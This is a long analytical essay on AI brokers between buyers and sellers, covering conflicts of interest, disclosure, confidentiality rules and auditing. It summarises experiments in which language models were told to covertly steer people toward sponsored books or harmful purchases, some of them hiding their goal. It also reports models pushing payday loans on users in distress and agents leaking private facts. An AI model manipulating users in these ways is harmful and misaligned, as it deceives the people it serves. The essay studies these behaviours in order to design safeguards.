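In the second variation, no trade can happen without the mediator's approval. It now approves lower-quality items and blocks better ones, because a seller with a poor item would otherwise claim higher costs to get a higher payment. Fan and colleagues warn that sellers of good items may leave the market because they earn little. The paper's example uses the same ranges, but an item now costs the seller 1.5 times its quality. Half of all pairs would gain from trading, but the mediator approves only about one pair in 18. No item with a quality above 1.5 sells, and about 86% of the possible gains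 disappear. The margins in this example are thin, so even a modest fee prevents many deals. Fan and colleagues also cite a milder result by Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2025). When the buyer's value doesn't depend on anything the seller knows and values are spread evenly, a profit-maximising broker preserves at least half of the possible gains.

An auditor who looks only for pressure to close would miss this kind of broker. The signs are failed talks between people who could have made a deal, and a gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. An operator can rule out much of the problem by publishing a fixed fee, showing both parties the same price and letting them trade without the broker's approval. These safeguards matter more for an AI broker than for the mediator in the model, which doesn't know at the start how keen a buyer is and has to leave buyers some of the gains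 so that they report it honestly. A broker that can already estimate a buyer's keenness from past deals could take most of that share too.

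## Telling the parties about the broker's interests

In the machine example, a buyer who knows how the broker chooses its recommendations can't lose on average by listening to it, while a buyer who wrongly thinks it is honest loses 20. Telling the buyer about the broker's interests could therefore help protect him, but only if he knows what to do with the information. The operator can tell him without changing how it earns its money. In experiments with both AI and human advisers, many people who learned of a conflict of interest followed the advice anyway.

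### Sponsored books and harmful purchases

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. Some participants used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2), which listed the sponsored books first. For some of these participants the model described every book neutrally, and for others it was told to persuade them to pick a sponsored one.

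A second study a few weeks later added two versions of the persuasion. In one, participants got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a label. In the other, the model was told to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Kept it after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
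| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the chat format alone made little difference. The instruction to persuade made a very large difference, and most people missed it. Participants in Project Deal, an experiment with AI representatives discussed below, didn't notice their worse deals either. Concealment reduced influence somewhat but made detection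 much rarer, which an operator worried about complaints might consider a good tradeoff.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Persuasion had raised the share by about 34 points compared with the neutral chat, so the labels may have removed nearly half of that increase or none of it. More than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

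After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. They kept it about equally often in every condition, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had created real conviction. But about two-thirds took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, and such choices are probably easy to steer.

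The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the three persuasion groups, about one in six of those who had kept their book now took the money. People who had seen the labels changed their minds about as often as the others, so something in the debriefing bothered them that they hadn't learned from the labels.

The models' tactics could easily work for a broker between two people. Caveats about the other books, and flat descriptions of them, predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise for the sponsored books did. A broker could treat the buyer's alternatives the same way, by dwelling on the risks of waiting for another seller. The buyer can't skip the promotion and read only the advice, because the same sentences contain both.

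The effect may not be the same size in the sale. A shopper may well lose little by choosing one novel over another, while the buyer in the sale loses 1 for every 1 that the price rises, so he has more reason to resist. On the other hand, the shoppers had revealed nothing more sensitive than their taste in books, and they didn't believe they were dealing with a neutral mediator.

The sponsored books were also no worse than the others, on average. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI can steer people towards options that are bad for them. The study gave 233 participants hypothetical scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably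 didn't exist, one that was too expensive and one with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. One version of the model was neutral, while another had a secret goal of promoting one of the harmful options.

In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative version, which had a secret goal, and 28% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third version, which had both a secret goal and a list of proven manipulation techniques, did no better than the first. After the shopping conversations, 87% of those who had talked to the version with only a secret goal called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them about one.

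Participants weren't spending their own money, and the products had no names or brands they could check. The model also knew each participant's personality traits from a questionnaire. We therefore can't use the trial to estimate how much a broker would cost a real buyer. It does suggest that giving a broker a goal can be enough to make it manipulate people, so a review of its instructions for manipulative techniques could miss the problem.

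### Warnings about human advisers

Research on human advisers suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest might make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds. Their advisers, also students, could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, the guessers learned about it.

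Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that the jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who wanted an accurate guess suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Disclosure raised the suggestions by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. The guessers' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. With disclosure, guessers earned less ($1.25 a round against $1.59) and advisers earned more ($1.86 against $1.50), although these two differences fell just short of statistical significance.

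The same pattern appeared when 261 people estimated the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) propose that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned.

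It is unclear whether either explanation applies to a language model. In the book experiment, the models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. The operator may be the bigger concern. If disclosure makes buyers discount the broker's proposals, and the operator keeps whichever version of the broker earns the most, it may end up with one that exaggerates enough to compensate, even if nobody intended this.

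Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people took it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments showing that people can trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more obliged to follow it. Refusing can look like an accusation or an unwillingness to do the adviser a favour.

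People may feel less awkward about refusing software, and the labels on the books didn't increase compliance. But the awkwardness could return if a human mediator passes on the AI's proposal, or if the seller is waiting in the same chat. Loewenstein and colleagues found that the pressure eased when the information came privately from an outside source, when people decided in private and when they had time to think. An operator could easily arrange all three.

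In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish them, or when a norm of putting clients first applied. Cain and Banker (2020), who review these results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. For example, some advisers gave numbers outside the range that they knew contained the true value. Outside the laboratory, biased advice is often sincere, and a biased adviser can usually say that it was.

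A single proposal of 118 is just as easy to defend. But an operator can keep a record of every conversation its broker has, and an auditor can rerun the same case with a different payer, so a pattern of bias is easier to establish in software than in a doctor. Disclosure might work better for AI brokers than it has for human advisers, provided that someone checks for bias and finding it would hurt the operator.

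Disclosure may do more good by changing the operator's behaviour than by changing the buyer's. *Nothing to Declare*, which reports three experiments with real money, found that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid conflicts of interest. An operator that would have to announce "the seller pays us" might charge both sides instead, although equal fees can still give it a reason to favour whichever side returns more often. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of just revealing them.

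Sah and Feiler (2020) found that people may penalise advisers for disclosing a possible conflict of interest, even when the advice was good. If disclosure is voluntary, an honest operator could therefore lose customers to a competitor that stays silent, which is a reason to require every operator to disclose.

### Four things a party might be told

EU law now requires that the parties be told the broker is an AI, but this is probably the least useful disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that AI had generated the content. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing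 from the label. A buyer who didn't know could use the information to ask for a human or to be careful about invented facts, but he still wouldn't know which side the broker favours.

Knowing **who pays the broker** tells the buyer which way it may lean, but not how far. Suppose the buyer of the machine learns that the seller pays the broker. He should follow the broker's advice if it recommends only the sound machines and ignore it if it recommends every machine, but he still can't tell which it does. He doesn't need to know if he can have a machine inspected for 5. By inspecting each machine the broker recommends, he can expect to gain between 10 and 13.5, as long as it recommends all the sound ones.

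Without such a check, he has to correct for the bias mentally, and people are bad at this. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor, compared with 48% for advice that seemed good. On these figures, a buyer who thinks 100 is right and hears "118" would move to about 106 if the advice seemed poor and 109 if it seemed good.

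The buyer should therefore act on knowing who pays the broker, for example by looking up other sales or keeping his limit of 120 to himself. But a broker that knows less will find fewer good trades. A second opinion can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that it did so only when people heard both opinions at the same time and knew which adviser had the conflict of interest, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

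**The aim set in its instructions.** Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the AI label and quoted the chatbot's instructions to them, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points, half as much as without any disclosure. People also argued back more and judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

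The warning in the book experiment also told people that the chatbot would promote some products, but it seems to have had less effect. The two results may be closer than they look, because the effect of the labels was uncertain. Being told about the order to conceal may also have put the British participants on their guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered, because participants saw either all of it or none. They also measured stated opinions, and it may be easier to report a smaller change of mind than to turn down a book that sounds good.

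Reminders during the conversation might help more. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that flags manipulative messages, names the tactic and explains what hidden interest it may serve. In an experiment, 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden goal for advice. Those who saw the flags shifted their beliefs towards that goal 78% less than those who didn't. Earlier interviews with 12 people had shown that users read short tags beneath a message but rarely opened a side panel with the full list of tactics. A broker's disclosure would therefore probably work best next to the proposed price. Because the main experiment used only a manipulative adviser, it didn't test whether flags would also make people distrust an honest one.

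A buyer who knows the broker's aim can better judge how far to trust it than one who knows only who pays it. If the broker aims to close as many deals as possible, the buyer should doubt what it says about the seller's limit, for the reason Kydd gives. If it aims for a high price, the buyer should treat it as the seller's representative. But the broker's written instructions may not contain its bias, especially if the operator chose this version because it earned the most. The operator should therefore also disclose how it chooses between versions. Because the operator could lie about all of this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

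The broker can't reveal what the seller told it in confidence, but it can tell the buyer, "The seller has given me her limit in private, and I may not pass it on." The buyer then knows that any price the broker proposes might be based on both limits. He can ask what rule the broker follows in proposing a price, or refuse to give his own limit until it tells him.

The broker should give this notice in every case, because giving it only in some cases can reveal a secret. Suppose the buyer asks whether anyone else is bidding, and the broker answers when somebody is but says the information is confidential when nobody is. The buyer will soon learn that a refusal to answer means there are no other bidders.

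With facts about the item, however, a broker that admits it is withholding something can protect the buyer almost as well as if it had disclosed it. If a broker that would vouch for a sound machine admits that it has inspected this one and won't report the result, a sensible buyer will conclude that the machine is bad. But none of the experiments above tested whether ordinary buyers draw such conclusions from an AI's silence.

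### Asking for a comparison table

Parties can also protect themselves by asking for something other than a recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) had twelve language models act as booking assistants on a travel site with sponsoring airlines. Each model chose between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in 53.0%.

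Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1.0% and 0%. Eleven of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight at most once in 100 trials, and the twelfth did so eight times. The operator's instructions were less effective. When the operator instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%, while the user's request lowered it to 0%.

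The request contained a rule as well as a table, and the rule may explain most of the reduction. Telling the models to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and not to discuss sponsorship, was enough to cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. The prompts were scripted, so the experiment didn't measure how many travellers would think to ask for a table.

In the same study, the user's wealth affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations far more than the site's commission did. The model recommended the expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. A broker that learns that the buyer can afford 120 might therefore propose a higher price even if nobody pays it to do so, and the buyer could not detect this from a disclosure of its fees.

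Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another test, the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user was in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The keyword search used for these results counted even negative mentions as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare. Maier and colleagues argue that a person in distress is in no position to compare offers, which leaves the model's safety training as the only protection. They didn't try the table request in this case, so the exception is untested. It is plausible, though, because a table of three payday lenders would still leave out the option of not borrowing.

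The same weakness limits how much a table can help the buyer in the sale. The travel assistant had both fares, and the user could settle the matter by comparing them. A buyer who asks the broker for a table of similar sales sees only the rows the broker selects. If it leaves out the nine sales near 100, as in the earlier example, the three near 118 make that price look normal. The table might even make the price more convincing, much as irrelevant calculations persuaded listeners in the experiments by He and colleagues. The broker also cannot honestly include the number that would help the buyer most, the seller's 80, because she gave it in confidence.

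He can improve his chances by asking for every sale that fits a fixed description, such as the same model sold in the last six months, and for the total number. If the broker then leaves out nine of them, it has lied and can't defend the omission as a choice of emphasis. He can also search public listings himself or have his own AI representative do it. But if the sales appear only in the broker's records, someone with access to those records has to confirm that the list is complete.

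## Setting rules for confidences, proposals and refusal

Disclosure leaves the buyer to protect himself. An operator can also limit the broker's power over him by setting rules in advance for when the broker joins the negotiation, what it may ask and pass on, how it makes proposals, who may refuse them and what it records. When the broker joins affects all the other rules, because a broker that arrives after the parties have agreed on a price can do much less harm with what they tell it.

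### When the broker enters

| Entry | For | Against | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talks | Each side can work out privately what it wants | The broker can't find trades that depend on the other side's priorities | People become more attached to their demands |
| During the talks | The broker can calm a quarrel or rescue a failing deal | Anything it learns can still move the price | The price tends to move the same way after the broker speaks |
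| After a first deal | The parties have a deal to fall back on | The broker can't help people who never reach one | People save issues for the second round, and first deals get worse |

The AI mediator that Bergen and Kraus tested became involved before the students began their talks, and its frequent affirmation may have hardened their positions. The module that vetted each message rejected only 2.6%, because a single friendly reply does no harm. Operators have to review whole conversations to catch this problem.

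In 1985, Howard Raiffa of Harvard proposed that people who have just reached an agreement should try to improve it before carrying it out. He called the result a post-settlement settlement. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a version in which the parties ask each other whether they can make the deal better. In another version, a neutral third party talks to each side in confidence and proposes a new agreement, which replaces the old one only if both accept.

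Yang and Nyarko tested the second version with an AI in January 2026. They had 344 American adults negotiate in pairs over a web domain. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. In the control group, the first deal was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each party privately for three minutes. It had read the negotiation and the first deal, but not the parties' confidential instructions. It then used both interviews to write one revised agreement. Each party saw the two deals side by side and privately accepted or refused the revised one.

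Both parties accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs, only one party accepted in nine, and neither accepted in one. The new agreement kept the original price in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. It mainly added terms about when and how to pay (70 pairs) and who would handle the transfer and its fees (65 pairs). Only 12 of these pairs had written anything besides a price into their first deal.

People who used the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and rated its fairness at 5.55, compared with 4.84. They were also happier with the process and more likely to think the other side was satisfied, but they didn't find the agreement any clearer.

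Yang and Nyarko caution that they used one simple scenario with modest stakes, and measured what people said immediately afterwards instead of what they earned. The control group had no interview, so some of the effect may come from the extra attention or from hearing the new offer described as a "win-win". The two groups also filled up at different speeds, so they didn't take part at exactly the same times.

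Earlier software had much less success with the same idea. Yang and Nyarko cite a 1997 trial in which only three of 14 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, and a 2016 study in which 21 of 163 did. Those systems relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and people had to reopen bargaining to use a suggestion. The AI asked about preferences after the negotiation and wrote the new agreement itself. These differences probably helped a lot, though nobody has compared the two approaches on the same task.

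People can also speak more freely once they have fixed the price. Suppose the buyer in the sale needs the item by Friday. While the price is open, a seller who knows this can hold out for 118. Once they have settled on 100, the buyer can refuse any change, so he can safely tell the broker about his deadline. The seller can likewise admit that she wants to close quickly, which she would have hidden earlier to avoid seeming eager. Yang and Nyarko support this with an experiment by Onderstal and Yang, in which suppliers knew which project location a buyer would like best. When recommending that location early could drive down the price, 42% of suppliers did so, compared with 94% of the winners after the auction had set the price.

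This protection depends on the first deal being binding. If the seller can still back out, she can use the deadline to reopen the price. If she expects to sell to him again next year, she can also remember the deadline. A good fallback may not be enough to make people share information. Yang and Nyarko cite studies in which negotiators with better alternatives shared no more information, and sometimes less.

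Waiting for a first deal also has drawbacks. Eleven of the 172 pairs never reached one, so this kind of broker had nothing to offer them. In a sale where the buyer stops at 85 and the seller at 115, the parties need help before they agree. If the buyer's skilled AI representative has already got the price down to 82, a later broker will start from 82. An operator could let the broker in early only when talks have stalled, and forbid it to suggest a price unless both sides have accepted a rule for setting it.

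### What it may ask

To improve a deal after the price is settled at 100, a broker needs to know what early delivery is worth to the buyer and what it would cost the seller. It doesn't need to know that their limits are 80 and 120. A ban on asking for limits therefore barely hinders the broker at that stage, and it leaves the operator with less information to misuse or sell.

Before a first deal, the same ban could keep the broker from discovering that an agreement is possible. It may be enough for the broker to take a price from a published rule, such as the median of recent sales, and ask each side privately whether it would accept. If both agree to 100, they have a deal and the broker has learned only that 100 lies between their limits. If either refuses, the broker has to stop, because asking about a series of prices would reveal the limits.

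The broker's questions can also suggest terms that people hadn't considered. Yang and Nyarko told their AI interviewer to ask for background first and then suggest possible terms. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a position on it clearly wanted it. The AI probably raised the topic itself in many of those interviews. This does no harm if people decline. But if the operator also sells delivery, an interviewer that keeps mentioning delivery could create demand for it.

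Bergen and Kraus avoided this by telling their AI only to ask questions and never to suggest outcomes. But people may then overlook useful terms, as most pairs in the domain sale did. An operator that allows suggestions should watch for the same wish turning up in most interviews, especially if the operator profits from it. Bergen and Kraus also told the AI not to mention in its introduction that it was an AI, though it had to admit this if asked. That instruction is a poor model because people should know what they are talking to before they confide in it.

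The broker should let people correct any of their answers later. In the jersey dispute that Hale and Gratch studied, participants ranked the issues before and after the argument, and the two rankings were only moderately correlated (0.58).

### What it may pass on

An operator could forbid the broker to share anything it hears in private, let it share only what a party has explicitly approved, or trust it to judge what is appropriate to share. The last option is the most convenient, but current models aren't good enough at making that judgment.

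*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) gave eight models strict privacy instructions and tested them on 265 workplace tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or discharging a patient. Each task required some facts about the people involved and gave no reason to use the others. When one agent held everyone's information, between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 50% (Kimi K2.5) of the facts it had no reason to use appeared in its notes for the task in at least one of three attempts.

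The leaks were much more likely when a private detail was attached to a useful fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 36% of such details, but 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. For instance, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy at ten, but not that she has a medical appointment. In the sale, the seller may need to know that the buyer wants the item by Friday. She doesn't need to know that his shop opens on Saturday or that he has found no other supplier, facts that would help her raise the price.

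The people in these tasks all shared the same goals, and nobody was trying to extract secrets, as a seller might. On the other hand, the researchers measured leaks in working notes, and some of those details might never have reached another person.

Checking the output with the best filter tested reduced the leaks from 25% to about 6%, but it also reduced the share of required facts in the notes from 97% to 78%. In a system with one agent per user, giving the agents a shared memory raised the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

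Keeping each party's confidences separate from the start is safer. One process can interview the buyer and another the seller, with no shared memory, and the part that writes the proposal can receive only what each party has agreed to share. The system in the domain sale was less strict because its second stage read both interviews in full.

A proposal can reveal private information. If the broker suggests delivery by Friday, the seller can guess that the buyer is in a hurry. This matters little once the parties have a binding first deal, but before then the broker should ask the buyer whether it may raise delivery dates. Asking permission for each point takes time, and people may approve things without seeing how the other side could use them. If an operator finds one party acting on something that only the other party had told the broker, it should assume that the rule has failed.

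### One proposal or several

The American Arbitration Association's *Best Practice for Mediators* explains that people tend to reject an offer from an opponent that they might accept from a neutral party. This gives the neutral party a good reason to propose terms, but whoever writes the proposal also decides who benefits from it.

Suppose the parties have settled on 100, so each gains 20. As before, delivery this week would be worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 2. Payment in advance would be worth 3 to her and cost him 1. Adding both terms creates 10 in new gains, and the broker can divide them by adjusting the price:

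| Agreement | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|
| First deal at 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Both new terms at 100 | 29 | 21 |
| Both new terms at 104 | 25 | 25 |
| Both new terms at 108 | 21 | 29 |

All three new agreements are better for both sides than the first deal, so both should accept whichever one they see. Leaving the price unchanged gives the buyer nine-tenths of the new gains here, even though it seems neutral. The 73 unchanged prices in the domain sale therefore don't show that the AI divided the gains evenly. Someone could also have lost money even with the price unchanged, because the new terms covered transfer fees and payment dates, and the same sum is worth less when it is paid later.

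Offering several agreements gives the parties more of a say. The AI mediator in Hale and Gratch's experiment sometimes did this. In one dispute it offered a choice between an apology with 20% store credit and a return for a full refund, each with further terms. Negotiators who make several offers at once can avoid signaling which one they prefer, according to *post settlement settlement*, a collection of negotiation advice from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. That suits a mediator who doesn't want to seem to endorse a particular result.

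But if the broker shows the parties all three new agreements in the table, the buyer will choose 100 and the seller 108, and they will be haggling again. A menu can also favour one side while seeming to offer a choice. For example, prices of 106, 107 and 108 all favour the seller.

A single proposal works best when the parties can put a price on the terms and have agreed beforehand how to share the new gains. An equal split is easy to understand, but it gives each side a reason to exaggerate what a new term would cost it. Several proposals work better when only the parties can judge the alternatives, such as an apology or a refund. In either case, an operator should check how the new gains are divided across many deals, because one lopsided result can have an innocent explanation.

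### Who may refuse

When there is no first deal, letting either party veto the proposal protects the buyer only from paying more than 120 and the seller only from getting less than 80. Neither party's veto rules out a price in between, so the broker decides how to divide the entire surplus of 40.

If the buyer and seller have already agreed on 100, the buyer will refuse 118 because his gain would fall from 20 to 2. The seller will refuse 82 for the same reason. Neither will accept a worse price without something in return, so the first deal provides most of the protection. A broker can still get around that protection by telling the buyer that the seller is about to back out, or by influencing the first deal before making its own proposal.

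Yang and Nyarko treat the high acceptance rate as evidence that the AI routinely found agreements that left at least one party better off and neither worse off. That may well be true, since many of the added terms sound useful and easy to grant. But nobody measured what the agreements were worth to the parties, so the main evidence is that people accepted them, and they had other reasons to accept.

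Before negotiating, the participants had read that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". They could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement, judged on the price and the other terms, and they may have thought a longer agreement was more likely to earn it. Counting each person separately, 139 of 150 accepted. Their higher satisfaction isn't conclusive either, because in the study by Sabour and colleagues, most people called the AI helpful even when it was steering them towards harmful purchases.

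A veto also protects only people who can judge what they are accepting. Suppose the broker proposes raising the price from 100 to 105 if the seller guarantees repairs for two years. The seller expects the guarantee to cost her 2, so she expects to gain 3 and accepts. But the broker knows from its records that such guarantees cost sellers 15 on average, so she can expect to lose 10, even though both sides accepted freely and the broker said nothing false. The broker should have to tell each party what it estimates the new terms will cost them, and allow enough time to get advice.

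Vetoes can also encourage bargaining. If the broker improves its offer after a refusal, the seller has a reason to turn down 104 in the hope of 108. Yang and Nyarko avoided this by allowing only one proposal. A single proposal gives the broker more power over the terms, so the broker needs a rule for dividing the gains. An operator should be suspicious if nearly everyone accepts within seconds, or if almost all the refusals come from one side.

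The broker should also be free to tell the parties that it found nothing worth changing, and the operator shouldn't count this as a failure. In the domain sale, the broker added terms in all 75 pairs. Those deals may all have needed improving, but a system whose only task is to write a better agreement will tend to propose changes even when none are needed.

### Whether a broker can owe loyalty to both sides

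Someone who can't judge a proposal has to rely on the broker's loyalty. The law sometimes requires such loyalty of fiduciaries, people who hold power or information on another's behalf, such as trustees and lawyers. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 for treating companies that collect sensitive information similarly, as "information fiduciaries" that may not use it against the people it came from. Yang and Nyarko borrowed the term for their AI.

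Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if it also has to serve shareholders who profit from exploiting them. They feared calling companies fiduciaries would do little except delay stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen had confused a company's duties with those of its managers.

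Yang and Nyarko think the objection has less force for their AI, because it serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. This is true of a university experiment, but a marketplace that earns 3% from sellers and hopes to keep a dealer with 500 items a year has the conflict that Khan and Pozen describe.

A mediator also must deal with two users who want opposite things. While the price is open, it would propose 82 if it were fully loyal to the buyer, or 118 if fully loyal to the seller. Tuch is right that people can owe duties to several parties, but that doesn't settle which price the broker should choose. Trustees face a similar problem when one beneficiary wants income now and another wants growth, and they have a legal duty to be impartial between the two.

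A broker could take on narrower duties of this kind. It would not use a party's confidences against that party or let its own interests affect its proposals, and it would apply the same rule to both sides. These duties rule out using the buyer's secret limit to arrive at 118. They are easiest to keep after a first deal, when the parties can disagree only about the new gains. The duties also need to bind the operator, because only the operator can pay damages.

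### What to record, and what secure hardware can prove

The main argument for keeping records is that someone has to be able to show that the broker broke such a duty. Without records, the buyer can't find out whether his limit led to the price of 118.

But the records also contain what people most wanted to hide. Kim writes in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement* that mediation relies on private talks staying confidential. She warns that when companies put case files into unvetted AI tools, a third party may keep the data, and the companies may accidentally lose the legal privilege that protects their communications with lawyers. The same risks arise when people confide in an AI broker.

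A reasonable compromise is for the operator to store the model version, its instructions, the first deal, and every proposal and refusal, and to encrypt the private interviews. Only an auditor accepted by both sides could open the interviews, and the operator would delete them once the deadline for bringing a claim had passed. The arrangement fails if the operator uses the interviews to set prices or train its next broker, or if an auditor asks for a record and finds it missing.

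In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose much more secrecy. They start from the old problem that an inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but an investor who has seen it no longer needs to pay. In their proposal, an AI representative for each side bargains inside secure hardware that outsiders can't read. The system releases the invention and the payment together if the representatives reach a deal, and deletes everything if they don't.

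Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the inventor is afraid to reveal it, she keeps 40 and the investor gets nothing. In the secure space her agent can reveal everything, and in the model the two agents split the additional 60 equally. The investor pays her 70, so each of them ends up 30 better off.

AI agents make mistakes, so each party also sets a limit. The investor caps what his agent can spend, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one example, where inventions are worth at most 1, the investor stops gaining on average when the payment error reaches 0.4 without the cap, or 0.6 with it. But such limits still allow a range of prices, as the vetoes do in the sale. Stephenson and colleagues call errors in dividing the surplus "second-order", because both sides still do better than without a deal. That is fair if the aim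 is to make more deals possible, but the division is the main question for someone judging a broker between a buyer and a seller.

Deletion also destroys evidence. If the broker falsely told the buyer that nobody would sell for less than 130, and he walked away, no trace of the lie would remain. To prevent this, an operator could have the secure program keep a sealed copy for the auditor.

The hardware can show outsiders which program it is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how one widely used system does this. A separate processor on the chip computes a fingerprint of the software at launch and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacture. Anyone can compare the fingerprint with that of a published program. The chip also encrypts the program's memory, so the company that runs the server's other software can't read it.

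A broker could use this to prove that it runs the rule it announced, which would give it some of the commitment that most AI brokers lack. The proof has to cover the language model as well as the code around it, because interviews sent to a model on another company's server leave the protected space. The hardware generally stops outsiders from reading the program's memory but doesn't restrict what the program sends out, so someone has to read the code to find out what it can reveal and to whom.

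The report also doesn't show that the program is fair. The fingerprint is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. A program with a hidden backdoor gets a valid report, and so would a broker written to propose two below the buyer's limit every time. If the bias comes from the model's training, even someone who reads all the code may miss it, so the operator still has to test how the broker behaves.

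The hardware also has weaknesses. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the operating system and must place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard, but the attack takes only three minutes. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design relies on whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. If the operator used its own server room, the parties would still have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware, so someone independent should house the machine.

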